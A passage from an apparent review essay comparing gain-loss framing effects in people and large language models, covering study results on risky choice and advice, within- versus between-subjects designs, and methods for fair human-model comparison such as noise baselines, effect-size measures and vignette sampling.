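| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

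Without cards, every model showed the human pattern, and five of the six gaps were well above the roughly 25 points typical of people. The wording reversed the majority choice in four models, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly chose the sure option under both wordings.

The description of the sure option mentioned only what would be kept or only what would be lost, while the description of the gamble gave both possible results. This mismatch may account for part of the gap, as in DeKay's experiment with people. Repeating the test with complete descriptions would show how much of the gap it explains.

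The cards reduced the gap in 17 of 18 comparisons, but the reason is unclear. With cards, the model answered in two steps instead of one, so the format changed too. Most of the cards' content counted against the gamble, which could push a model towards the sure option without making it any less sensitive to wording. The cards also described outcomes both as saved and as lost, so prompts with cards usually contained both wordings. None of these explanations fits GPT-4o-mini, which under loss wording chose the sure option in 60% of runs with two cards but only 34% with four, although the extra cards mostly favoured the sure option.

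For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from one prompt, the outbreak where "400 people will die for certain". They chose the sure option in 73% and 66% of those runs, respectively, compared with at least 96% on every other scenario. That prompt closely resembles the published disease problem, so the models may have been repeating a familiar pattern, but the mention of deaths could also explain the lower rates.

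The size of the gap also depended on the exact sentences. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each of the four original scenarios, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Without cards, the gap varied across the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Each version had only 60 runs per wording, so sampling noise explains some of this variation, but not a difference of 50 points. A framing gap from one version of one problem is therefore a poor estimate of how susceptible a model is to framing in general.

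Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave older models two versions of a problem about money. In the first, the participant receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of winning $1,000. In the second, she receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves her with $1,500, and the gamble leaves her with $1,000 or $2,000.

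When choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble, most people take the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both versions in all 100 runs. The framing may not have affected its choice, or it may have always answered "B", the label of the sure option in both versions. The other three models switched letters between versions, so they weren't always choosing the same one, but they may have memorized the problem, which comes from a well-known 1979 paper.

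Bini and colleagues asked 12 models 16 such questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. The more advanced large models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors on the questions about beliefs, but 23 points less often on the questions about preferences. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued, but it shows that models can improve on questions with correct answers without making more consistent choices.

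### The same odds in a request for advice

People more often ask a chatbot for advice than to choose between gambles. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The prompt mentions either a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome or a 40% chance that it won't, and asks what the user should do. The model had to answer yes, no or uncertain. Seven models answered each scenario at four probability levels, with every prompt in a separate session.

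The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. Mentioning the chance of failure usually made the advice one step more negative: 60% of the changes were from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and another 32% were from "yes" to "uncertain". In total, 98% of the changes involved "uncertain", and the recommendation switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases.

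| Model | Recommendation changed | Switched between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

Zhang and colleagues checked how much of this was random variation by running 32 of the scenarios three times each on three of the models, with the prompts rewritten in a more conversational style. Two answers to the same prompt differed 7% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed 34% of the time. So most of the effect isn't random variation, and it doesn't depend on the original template. The rate at which gain and loss answers differed varied more between models in this test, from 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

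Loss wording makes people more willing to gamble in the disease problem, but here it made models less willing to recommend a risky step. The two results are consistent because they involve different kinds of framing. A request for advice describes one course of action by its chance of success or failure, which is attribute framing, like the "fat" label that lowered ratings of ground beef.

As with the beef, the wording might carry information. A user who writes that an investment has a 40% chance of not paying off may be more worried about losing money than one who writes that it has a 60% chance of paying off, and a good adviser could take that into account. Zhang and colleagues had two people check that each pair of prompts gave the same facts and consequences, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that a model infers something from the user's choice of words. If the prompt attributed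 the figure to a standard form that reports only failure rates, the wording would reveal nothing about the user, and any remaining shift in the model's answer would be harder to defend.

A change from "no" to "uncertain" is also less serious than one from "no" to "yes". If a model is nearly undecided, a slight shift in its assessment may be enough to change the label. However, three people rated 140 pairs of responses on a five-point scale without knowing the wording, and they judged that the responses to loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and guided the user more firmly (3.55 against 3.23).

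### Wordings that are only roughly equivalent

Other studies report large framing effects using descriptions that aren't strictly equivalent. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, used a voting dilemma in which people who choose A always survive, while people who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. One version states that choosing A guarantees survival. The other describes what happens if a majority chooses A and what happens if a majority chooses B. The share choosing B was higher in the second version for all eight model families, by 18 percentage points for Grok, 65 for GPT and 90 for Claude.

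Wang and Zhang consider the versions logically equivalent, but only the first states that every living human must choose, and only the first settles what happens in a tie. More importantly, the wording can affect how other voters behave. If everyone reads the same text stressing that A is safe, each voter has reason to expect fewer votes for B, which makes B more dangerous. A rational voter could therefore answer the versions differently. The sizes of the shifts are also rough estimates, because the experiment had only five runs per model for each wording.

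In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) changed the situation as well as the wording. In one scenario, a coach with two minutes left in a championship game is either tied or 15 points behind. The five models, taken together, chose the safest tactic 89% of the time when tied and the riskiest 86% of the time when behind. In both situations, the options have the same expected number of points, but half a point is worth much more to a tied team than to one 15 points down, so taking more risk when behind makes sense. In a scenario about changing careers, all five models took less risk in the loss version, so Payne's results depend more on the situation than on losses themselves.

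*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky, 2025) introduced WildFrame, a dataset that has the advantage of using real sentences. The researchers took 1,000 texts with a clear sentiment, rewrote each in a more positive or more negative light, and asked people and 11 models to judge the sentiment again. Every model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher, and positive rewriting influenced both groups more than negative rewriting. But a more positive version of a text doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as the original, so a reader who judges it differently may be reading it correctly. The results show that models pick up tone much as people do, which could contribute to framing effects, but they aren't evidence that models violate description invariance.

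### Whether reasoning models are immune

Ge and colleagues report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain-loss framing and that conversational models are highly sensitive to it. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models they tested, changed its recommendation in a third of the cases in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Both studies tested this model, so the conflict probably comes from differences between their tests.

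In one of Ge and colleagues' three pairs, the gain version offers a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and 3,500 for certain. The loss version puts the word "Lose" in front of the same amounts. Unlike Bini and colleagues' problem, it doesn't first give the participant money to lose. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so description invariance doesn't require the same choice in both versions.

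The scoring reflects this. Let p(gain) be the share of runs in which a model chooses the gamble in the gain version, and p(loss) the share in the loss version. Averaged over all the pairs and ways of presenting them, the score is:

Frame consistency = 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A model gets a perfect score if its preference reverses completely when the signs do. This suits an agent that maximises expected value, which should prefer the gamble in the gain version (4,000 against 3,500 on average) and the sure option in the loss version. But other agents do well too:

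| How the agent chooses | p(gain) | p(loss) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cautious with gains, bold with losses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second row shows the pattern psychologists usually associate with framing, yet it gets a perfect score. The third row gets the worst possible score, although expected utility theory allows it for someone who dislikes risk. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent is unaffected by framing.

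This may also explain why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that 360 people given the same gambles were more frame-consistent than the conversational models. People's choices were split much more evenly than the models', and their choices between losses were close to random when the text stated the probabilities. A group that splits nearly evenly in both versions gets a good consistency score whether or not the wording affects its choices.

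Ge and colleagues show that reasoning models' choices closely follow expected value. The correlation between the two was at least 0.86 for the reasoning models from major companies and below 0.5 for their conversational counterparts. Comparisons between open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes this difference. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, but a version of it for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. The models fell into the same two groups when the researchers changed the opening words of the prompt.

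However, choosing by expected value protects a model from framing only if the question contains the numbers it needs. The prompts in the study of advice gave a probability but didn't say how good or bad the outcomes would be, so a model couldn't calculate an expected value. Even the best reasoner must then use judgment, which wording can influence. Payne's results fit this explanation. The reasoning models o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 (with thinking enabled) shifted between his gain and loss scenarios, but the effect disappeared for o3 when he reduced the scenarios to symbols.

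Kelly and colleagues also found that reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer in text. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 points on visual ones.

The explanation is still tentative. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much reasoning GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and their limit of 1,500 tokens per answer may have restricted it. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would give a reasoning model complete descriptions of a sure option and a gamble with the same expected value, worded as gains in some sessions and as losses in others.

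The gain-loss studies also tested older models than those now in use, the most recent being GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kelly and colleagues tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, but on questions with correct answers. Their results give some reason to expect newer models to be more consistent on calculations, but little reason to expect this on advice.

### Fixes by prompt

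Telling a model to be rational doesn't help much. Bini and colleagues instructed their 12 models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, which made rational answers to the questions about preferences only 4 points more common. On the three questions based on prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help further. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, made rational answers to these questions 29 points less common than they were with the simple instruction. The models may have imitated the behaviour in the summary instead of avoiding it. Newer models follow instructions better, so these results may be out of date.

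Asking a model to explain its choice has mixed effects. Ge and colleagues found that most models' choices moved closer to expected value when the prompt asked for one sentence of explanation, but often moved away again when it asked for a mathematical explanation. The prompt mentioned the choice before the explanation, and a model that writes its answer first can't use the explanation to reach that answer. A prompt that asks for the working first might do better.

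Zhang and colleagues tried two fixes on the conversational versions of their prompts. The first told the models to identify the chances of both success and failure and to ignore how the prompt phrases them. This reduced the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 22.8%. The models could evidently follow the instruction some of the time, but the wording still affected their recommendations.

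The second fix replaced the user's sentence with a standard one giving both probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% chance that it will not. The gain and loss versions both become the same standard sentence, so the model receives the same prompt twice. As one would expect, the share of recommendations that still changed, 6.7%, is about the same as the 7% difference between repeated answers to one prompt.

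This is a useful fix for a company that runs an advice service, since software could rewrite users' questions before they reach the model. But the researchers, not the model, translated the descriptions into a standard form, so the result doesn't show that the model treats them as equivalent. Zhang and colleagues' standard sentence puts the positive outcome first, and one that put the negative outcome first might produce advice that is just as consistent but more cautious.

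## Seeing both wordings or only one

In most framing experiments, each participant reads only one version of the problem, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' answers. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) describes this between-subjects design as the traditional approach in experimental economics. In a within-subject design, each participant answers both versions, so the researcher can see who changes their answer.

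### What two groups can show about one person

In the original disease problem, 72% of one group chose the sure option under the gain wording and 22% of another group chose it under the loss wording. Nobody answered both versions, but the figures still limit how many people would have answered them differently. This assumes that the two groups would have answered alike if they had read the same version, and that each person had a fixed answer to each version.

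Let c be the share of people who would switch in the unexpected direction, gambling under the gain wording and taking the sure option under the loss wording. To produce a gap of 50 points, the share who would switch in the expected direction must be 50 points larger than c. Then:

Share who would switch = 50% + 2c

The value of c can range from 0 to 22%, because only 22% of people chose the sure option under the loss wording. So between 50% and 94% of people would have answered the two versions differently. At the upper limit, 72% would switch in the expected direction, 22% would switch in the opposite direction, and 6% would gamble both times.

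With the more typical figures of 63% and 41% from the 1999 meta-analysis, the share of people who would switch could be anywhere from 22% to 96%. It is probably near the lower end, since people have little reason to switch in the unexpected direction, but a between-subjects experiment can't confirm this.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, apart from chance. The assumption of fixed answers is harder to defend, because people's choices vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose instead that every student had a 72% chance of choosing the sure option under the gain wording and a 22% chance under the loss wording. The wording would then affect everyone, but a student who answered both versions independently would give different answers only 62% of the time (0.72 × 0.78 + 0.28 × 0.22). She would also give different answers 40% of the time if she answered the gain version twice (2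 × 0.72 × 0.28). So one person's answers to the two versions can't prove whether the wording affected her.

### When the same people answer both versions

Aczel, Szollosi and Bago write in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* that psychologists have long assumed that participants who work out the purpose of a within-subject experiment will override their initial answer to be consistent. Researchers therefore use delays and unrelated tasks to try to keep participants from noticing that the versions match.

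In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 292 Princeton students both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programmes. Of these students, 72% chose the same option both times. Three quarters of those who switched did so in the expected direction. Frisch in 1993 and Stanovich and West in 1998 had found similar rates.

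About 21% of the students switched in the expected direction and 7% in the other, a framing gap of 14 points. The students' first answers alone amount to a between-subjects experiment, in which the gap was 32 points (75% against 43%). By the calculation above, at least 32% of students should then have switched, but only 28% did. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the fall in the gap from 32 to 14 points is harder to attribute to chance. The gap should have stayed near 32 if reading the first version had no influence on the second answer, and it would have been zero if everyone had repeated their first answer.

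Two other experiments allow the same comparison. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave 89 students both versions of the disease problem, either on one page or on separate pages. Gosling and Moutier (2017), in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, had 96 students in Paris make four choices. In each, the student received €50 and could either keep part of it for certain or gamble to keep all of it.

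| Study | Time between versions | Gap on first answers (points) | Gap over all answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeBoeuf and Shafir | About 50 minutes | 32 | 14 |
| Lambdin and Shaffer | None | 49 | 28 |
| Gosling and Moutier | None | 22 | 17 |

The gap shrank in all three studies but did not disappear. Gosling and Moutier's figures average over two kinds of gamble. With a 70% chance of keeping all the money, the gap was 50 points on first answers and 31 over all answers. With a 30% chance, neither comparison showed a reliable effect.

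If people repeat their first answer because they remember the first version, a longer delay between versions should preserve more of the gap. The studies in the table don't show this pattern, but they differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Lambdin and Shaffer found no significant difference between students who saw the versions on one page and those who saw them on separate pages, but their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Gosling and Moutier found no significant effect of order, but they had only 24 students in each order.

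How easily people can see the match may matter more than the delay. Lambdin and Shaffer also gave their students a choice between two lotteries in which the prize depended on the colour of a marble. One lottery was at least as good as the other for every colour. A second version merged colours with the same prize, which made the better lottery harder to identify. The students chose the better lottery 96% of the time in the first version and 33% in the second. On first answers alone, the figures were 96% and 39%, so seeing both versions didn't help.

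Lambdin and Shaffer then asked 72 other students to guess what the researchers were testing. For the disease problem, 32% guessed correctly, compared with 3% for the lotteries. This fits the idea that people make their answers agree when they notice that the two wordings match, though two problems are limited evidence.

LeBoeuf and Shafir found a similar pattern using a questionnaire that measured how much each student enjoyed effortful thinking. The wording affected the first answers of high and low scorers equally, but 79% of the high scorers chose the same option under both wordings, compared with 65% of the low scorers. The high scorers seem to have been better at keeping their answers consistent but no better at resisting the first wording. When Levin and colleagues presented the two versions a week apart, scores on the same questionnaire did not predict consistency, perhaps because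 even thoughtful people no longer connected the two problems.

People can show a framing effect even when they answer both wordings many times. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, 43 students made hundreds of choices. The numbers in the problems varied, and students had one or three seconds to make each choice. They gambled 60.1% of the time under the loss wording and 39.9% under the gain wording. The time limit gave them little chance to work out which problems matched.

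### What people say about the match

In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) tested whether people themselves accept that the two descriptions are of the same thing, which is called recognised equivalence. Thirty-one students first answered nine pairs of problems on a computer, and the two problems in a pair never appeared consecutively. They then saw each pair together and said whether the two situations should be treated the same way or differently.

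| What changed between the two versions | Students who answered differently | Students who said the versions should be treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| Disease programmes described by lives saved or deaths | 65% | 10% |
| Petrol with a cash discount or a card surcharge | 23% | 0% |
| Driving to another shop to save $5 on a $125 jacket or on a $15 calculator | 52% | 43% |

For the disease problem, at least 55% of the students (65 minus 10) must have answered the two versions differently while also saying that the versions deserved the same treatment. Frisch calls this a true framing effect. The 65% isn't comparable with LeBoeuf and Shafir's 28%, because Frisch's students rated their preference from 1 to 10, and any change in the rating counted as a different answer.

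In other cases, people stood by their different answers. Most of the students expected to play more tennis with a painful elbow if they had paid $300 to join a club, and most also said that the payment should matter. Economists usually consider this a mistake, since the money is gone whether or not they play, but the students didn't accept that the two situations were equivalent. Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect.

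The petrol problem showed no framing effect, contrary to what loss aversion predicts. The students may have found this match especially easy to see.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 31 students. Some may also have taken the question for a logic test and so said that the disease versions deserved the same treatment. Frisch did not ask them to choose again, so the study doesn't show whether they would have corrected the mismatch or which answer they would have kept.

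Accepting that two wordings describe the same options may not be enough to settle the choice. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite Kahneman and Tversky's observation that people who know both wordings often still feel drawn to a different option by each. They compare this to a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, even when the viewer knows about both.

### Which design is the better test of rationality

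According to Lambdin and Shaffer, Kahneman and others have argued that ordinary life is more like a between-subjects experiment. People usually face decisions one at a time, in whatever wording they happen to meet. A patient may hear only a treatment's survival rate and never think about its death rate. Someone who corrects every inconsistency she notices could still make many choices that depend on the wording. For Kahneman, preferences are therefore coherent only if they stay consistent even when the questions are asked separately.

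The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objects that between-subjects comparisons can mislead. He asked some people to rate how large the number 9 is and others to rate 221, and 9 received the higher rating. Presumably people compared 9 with other single-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Nobody had to believe that 9 is larger than 221 to produce this result. Inconsistent answers would justify calling people irrational only if the same people had seen both versions.

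Birnbaum's example is a good reason to be careful with ratings, because "large" means different things in different contexts. This ambiguity is less of a problem for the disease experiment, in which participants see both programmes and choose between them. The wording may well lead them to compare the outcomes with different reference points, but in prospect theory that is how the framing effect arises, not a flaw in the measurement.

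The within-subject test can also be too lenient. A student who takes the sure option under the gain wording and repeats her answer 50 minutes later under the loss wording counts as consistent, even if she would have gambled both times had she read the loss version first. LeBoeuf and Shafir call this consistency "an artifact of sorts". The first answer may be arbitrary and still determine the later one, as with prices that follow an anchor.

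In other cases the test is too harsh, because people sometimes switch for no particular reason. The 7% of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students who switched in the unexpected direction may have done this. If random switches were equally common in both directions, only about 14% of the students switched because of the wording. Asking another group the same version twice would give a better estimate.

The best evidence that someone violates a standard she accepts is that she consistently gives different answers to two wordings she agrees are equivalent. But if the question is whether she had a preference before she read either wording, her first answer is more informative than her ability to repeat it.

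### Each session as a first encounter

A language model in a new session is like a participant who sees only one wording. But every session uses the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's probabilities. Comparing sessions is therefore not quite a between-subjects design, in which the two groups contain different people.

Suppose a model takes the sure option in 80% of sessions with the gain wording and 30% of sessions with the loss wording. If these were two groups of people, anywhere from 50% to 90% of them might choose differently under the other wording. The model is a single system rather than a mixture of different people, so the wording has changed its probability of taking the sure option by about 50 percentage points, provided the company didn't update the model or its hidden instructions between sessions.

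The model's answers usually vary by chance too, but researchers can measure how much by running the same prompt many times. That is harder with a person, who would remember her earlier answers if asked the same question hundreds of times.

Comparing sessions isn't a within-subject design either, because the model can't use its answer from one session to keep its answer consistent in another. The closest human equivalent would be someone who completely forgot the first version before reading the second. The conflicting answers come from a single subject only if we treat the weights, rather than each session, as the subject.

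Kahneman's argument applies well to ordinary use of these models, because two people with the same problem may describe it differently and receive different advice without seeing each other's answers.

### Putting both versions in one conversation

The studies of gain-loss framing by Chandramouli and Gernand and by Zhang and colleagues ran each version in a separate session. They show how the wording affects a model's answers, but not whether the model would make its answers agree if it had both versions in front of it. To test this, a researcher could put both in one conversation and vary the order:

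| What guides the answers | Gain wording first | Loss wording first |
|---|---|---|
| A settled preference for the sure option | Sure, then sure | Sure, then sure |
| The first answer, which the model copies | Sure, then sure | Gamble, then gamble |
| The wording of each version | Sure, then gamble | Gamble, then sure |

If every conversation began with the gain wording, copying would look the same as a settled preference.

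The researcher could also check for copying by changing the substance of the second problem. For example, the sure option could save only 50 people instead of 200, while the gamble stayed the same. A model that first took the sure option would have a good reason to reconsider, so repeating the answer would suggest copying. The researcher could also edit the transcript to show the opposite of the model's first answer, which is difficult to do with people. If the second answer changed to match, the model would be following the transcript rather than a settled preference.

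To test whether a model can repair the inconsistency, a researcher could point out that it gave different answers to two equivalent versions, then ask for a final choice. If the model chose the same option across many conversations, whichever wording came first, that would be evidence of a preference that holds when it compares the wordings. If it always kept its most recent answer, it would resolve the contradiction without showing such a preference.

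A model may also change its answer only because the user has criticised it. To detect this, the researcher could sometimes falsely claim that two different problems are equivalent. If the model revised its answer as readily as it does when the problems really are equivalent, it would be deferring to the user. Before mentioning any mismatch between its answers, the researcher could also ask the model whether the versions should be treated the same, as Frisch did with students. The model would then have accepted the equivalence before it had an inconsistency to justify.

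## How to compare people and language models fairly

In typical human experiments on risky choice, the framing gap is about 25 percentage points. In Chandramouli and Gernand's test of six models, it ranged from 27 to 79. These figures alone don't show that wording affects the models more than it affects people, because the studies used different texts and procedures, and a percentage doesn't mean the same thing for one model answering 120 times as for 120 people answering once.

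### Separating wording from noise

A changed answer is evidence of a framing effect only if answers change less often when the wording stays the same. In Zhang and colleagues' study of advice, answers differed 7% of the time when the same wording was repeated, compared with 34% between gain and loss versions. The researchers had set the temperature to 0, which is supposed to remove such noise. This rate would probably be higher at a higher temperature, so researchers need to measure it at the setting they use for the main comparison.

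The baseline should also use the same number of answers as the comparison between wordings. Suppose a model gives its usual answer in 90% of runs, whatever the wording. Two of its answers will differ 18% of the time, but a set of five will contain at least one disagreement 41% of the time. A researcher who compared one answer to each of five wordings with two answers to the same wording would find a wording effect that doesn't exist. *BiAxisBias* (2026), which examines how tests of bias depend on the prompt, avoids this by comparing sets of three wordings with sets of three identical calls.

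Disagreement rates are not on the same scale as framing gaps. Let p be the chance that a model takes the sure option under gain wording, and q the chance under loss wording. Two answers to the gain version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the loss version with probability 2q(1 − q). A gain answer and a loss answer disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives:

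Extra disagreement due to wording = (p − q)²

A framing gap of 25 points therefore adds only about 6 points of disagreement. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, wording added 27 points. If we treat each prompt as having two plausible answers, that corresponds to a typical shift of about 52 points in the chance of a given recommendation. Comparing the study's 34% with the human gap of 25 points would make the two effects look much more similar than they are.

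Most human studies, including LeBoeuf and Shafir's, have no noise baseline at all.

### Runs, models and vignettes

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) ran 100 sessions of a model in each condition and treated each session as analogous to a participant. This practice is common, but 100 sessions of one model aren't a sample of 100 people. Running more sessions gives a more precise estimate for that model and prompt but no evidence about other models, and with enough sessions even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

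Testing more models helps, but models from one developer often share data and training methods, so they aren't independent. For example, *CogBattery* (2026) compares people with 54 models on 13 psychological tasks, but those models come from only 23 families. It seems best to report each model's results separately and compare them with the spread among individual people, not just with the average.

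Vignettes raise the same problem. Testing one story thoroughly doesn't tell a researcher what would happen with another. Psychologists have long known this, and *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), on designing behavioural experiments with simulated participants, cites Herbert Clark's 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Chandramouli and Gernand used only four scenarios, and they acknowledge that their margins of error mainly reflect variation between repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues instead calculated theirs by resampling their 240 scenarios, so their range of 30.5% to 34.4% for changed recommendations takes into account that other scenarios of the same kind might have given a different result.

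Suppose a model's framing gap varies between vignettes with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researcher can run the model 2,400 times.

| Design | Runs per wording of each vignette | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 vignettes | 300 | about 10 points |
| 240 vignettes | 5 | about 2.4 points |

With four vignettes, even an unlimited number of runs would leave the standard error at 10 points. DeKay and colleagues ran metastudies with people for this reason. *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* explains that many tiny experiments give more precision than a few larger ones with the same total number of participants. Metastudies suit models even better, because a new vignette costs no more to run than a repeat of an old one. The vignettes should also use different numbers, because people's framing effects are smaller at extreme probabilities, according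 to *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*.

### Why near-certain answers inflate the gap

Cohen's h is a common measure of the difference between two proportions. It gives more weight to a change near 0% or 100% than to an equal change near 50%:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

In the original disease problem, 72% of participants chose the sure option under gain wording and 22% under loss wording. In Chandramouli and Gernand's test without information cards, GPT-4.1 chose it 100% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording.

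- Students: h ≈ 2.03 − 0.98 = 1.05
- GPT-4.1: h ≈ 3.14 − 1.33 = 1.81

GPT-4.1's gap is only 12 points larger than the students', but its h is more than 70% larger, partly because it chose the sure option in all 120 runs with gain wording. That could also happen if its true probability of choosing that option were 97.5%, in which case h would be about 1.5.

A more serious problem is that both measures depend on how consistently the chooser follows its preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between pairs of investments and described their choices with a standard formula from economics:

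P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (V(A) − V(B))))

V is the value the chooser places on each option, and the scale κ determines how much a difference in value affects the choice. When κ is low, the choice is close to a coin toss unless the values differ a lot, whereas a high κ makes the choice nearly certain even when they differ only a little. The estimates of κ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to almost forty times that, 1.482, for Gemma 4 31B.

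The table treats the students in the original experiment as one chooser and changes only κ. In each row, the wording has the same effect on how the chooser values the options.

| Scale (κ) | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap (points) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the students' | 58% | 40% | 18 | 0.37 |
| The students' | 72% | 22% | 50 | 1.05 |
| Three times the students' | 94% | 2% | 92 | 2.37 |

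GPT-4.1's larger h could therefore mean that its answers are less random, not that the wording has a greater effect on what it values. The students' figures are also averages across people, and some students may have switched with near certainty, so we can't conclude that GPT-4.1 is less consistent than a typical student who shows the effect.

A wording effect can also be hard to see when the answer is nearly certain. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap across all versions of the scenarios fell from 30 points without cards to 8 points with four cards. But in their regression, the effect of loss wording on the log-odds was about −2.1 in both cases. The cards seem to have made the sure option so attractive that the wording rarely changed the choice, even though it may have mattered just as much.

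One solution is to measure the effect of wording in lives. A researcher could vary the number of people saved by the sure option and find the number at which the chooser takes it half the time. The two options have equal value at that point, so κ makes no difference. If the number were 150 under gain wording and 210 under loss wording, the effect of the wording would be 60 lives. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of risk aversion are independent of κ for a similar reason, and they varied less than fourfold between models.

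### Matching the text, the task and the time to think

Some tests of language models, such as adding a line break to the prompt, have no obvious human equivalent. Answer-order effects in surveys are a closer equivalent, since respondents tend to favour options near the top of a printed list or near the end of a list that an interviewer reads aloud.

Models can be much more extreme than people in favouring one label. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical investments labelled A and B. Nine of the 12 models put an average of at least 95% of their probability on one label. This bias distorts choices between options that differ. Suppose a model's preference for the sure option adds 1 to its log odds, and the label A adds 2. The model will choose the sure option 95% of the time when it is labelled A and 27% of the time when it is labelled B. Averaging the two gives 61%, but without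 the label bias the figure would be 73%. Buchanan and Foster remove the bias by averaging the log odds instead, which works as long as the label has the same effect in both orders.

People and models must also follow the same procedure. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, and those who opened no more than one information card showed a gap of 19 points. This is smaller than any model's gap without cards, but the two aren't comparable, and Chandramouli and Gernand sensibly don't compare their sizes. Every student answered the two gain scenarios before the two loss scenarios, and each topic appeared in only one wording, so the students' gap could come partly from the topics or from fatigue. Students also chose how many cards to open and read them one at a time, while the models had to name their cards before reading any.

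Response options can change the result even when the scenarios are the same. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all the changed recommendations involved the answer "uncertain", which the disease problem doesn't offer. If the models had been forced to say yes or no, some of these changes would have disappeared and others would have become reversals. The 7- and 11-point rating scales in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) record even smaller changes, such as one-point shifts that wouldn't affect a choice between two options.

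A fair test also needs some easy questions to show whether the participant can do the task at all. CogBattery illustrates this with the n-back task, in which participants watch a sequence and say whether each item matches the one a fixed number of steps back. An item that matches one at the wrong distance is called a lure, and both people and models mistake lures for real matches. But the models also reported many matches for items that weren't lures, so their errors on lures partly reflect generally poor performance. For framing, the equivalent is a choice in which one option is clearly better. A model that often picks the worse option may not be weighing the outcomes at all.

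Matching the time to think is harder, because nobody knows how many tokens of reasoning correspond to a minute of human thought. Buchanan and Foster required models to answer with a single token and liken the result to fast, intuitive human judgment. Comparing such answers with those of people who had unlimited time would be unfair. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* instead gives models increasing amounts of reasoning on the same 30 questions, chosen before the first run. Time limits can similarly vary how long people think. A researcher could then compare how the framing effect changes with more thought in people and in models, without deciding which amounts are equivalent.

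### Models that have read the experiment

The disease problem appears in textbooks, papers and websites, so it was probably in most models' training data, often with the percentages of people who chose each option. A model could show a framing effect because it reproduces the usual answer to this problem. It could also have learned the more general pattern that people take sure gains but gamble to avoid losses, and imitate that.

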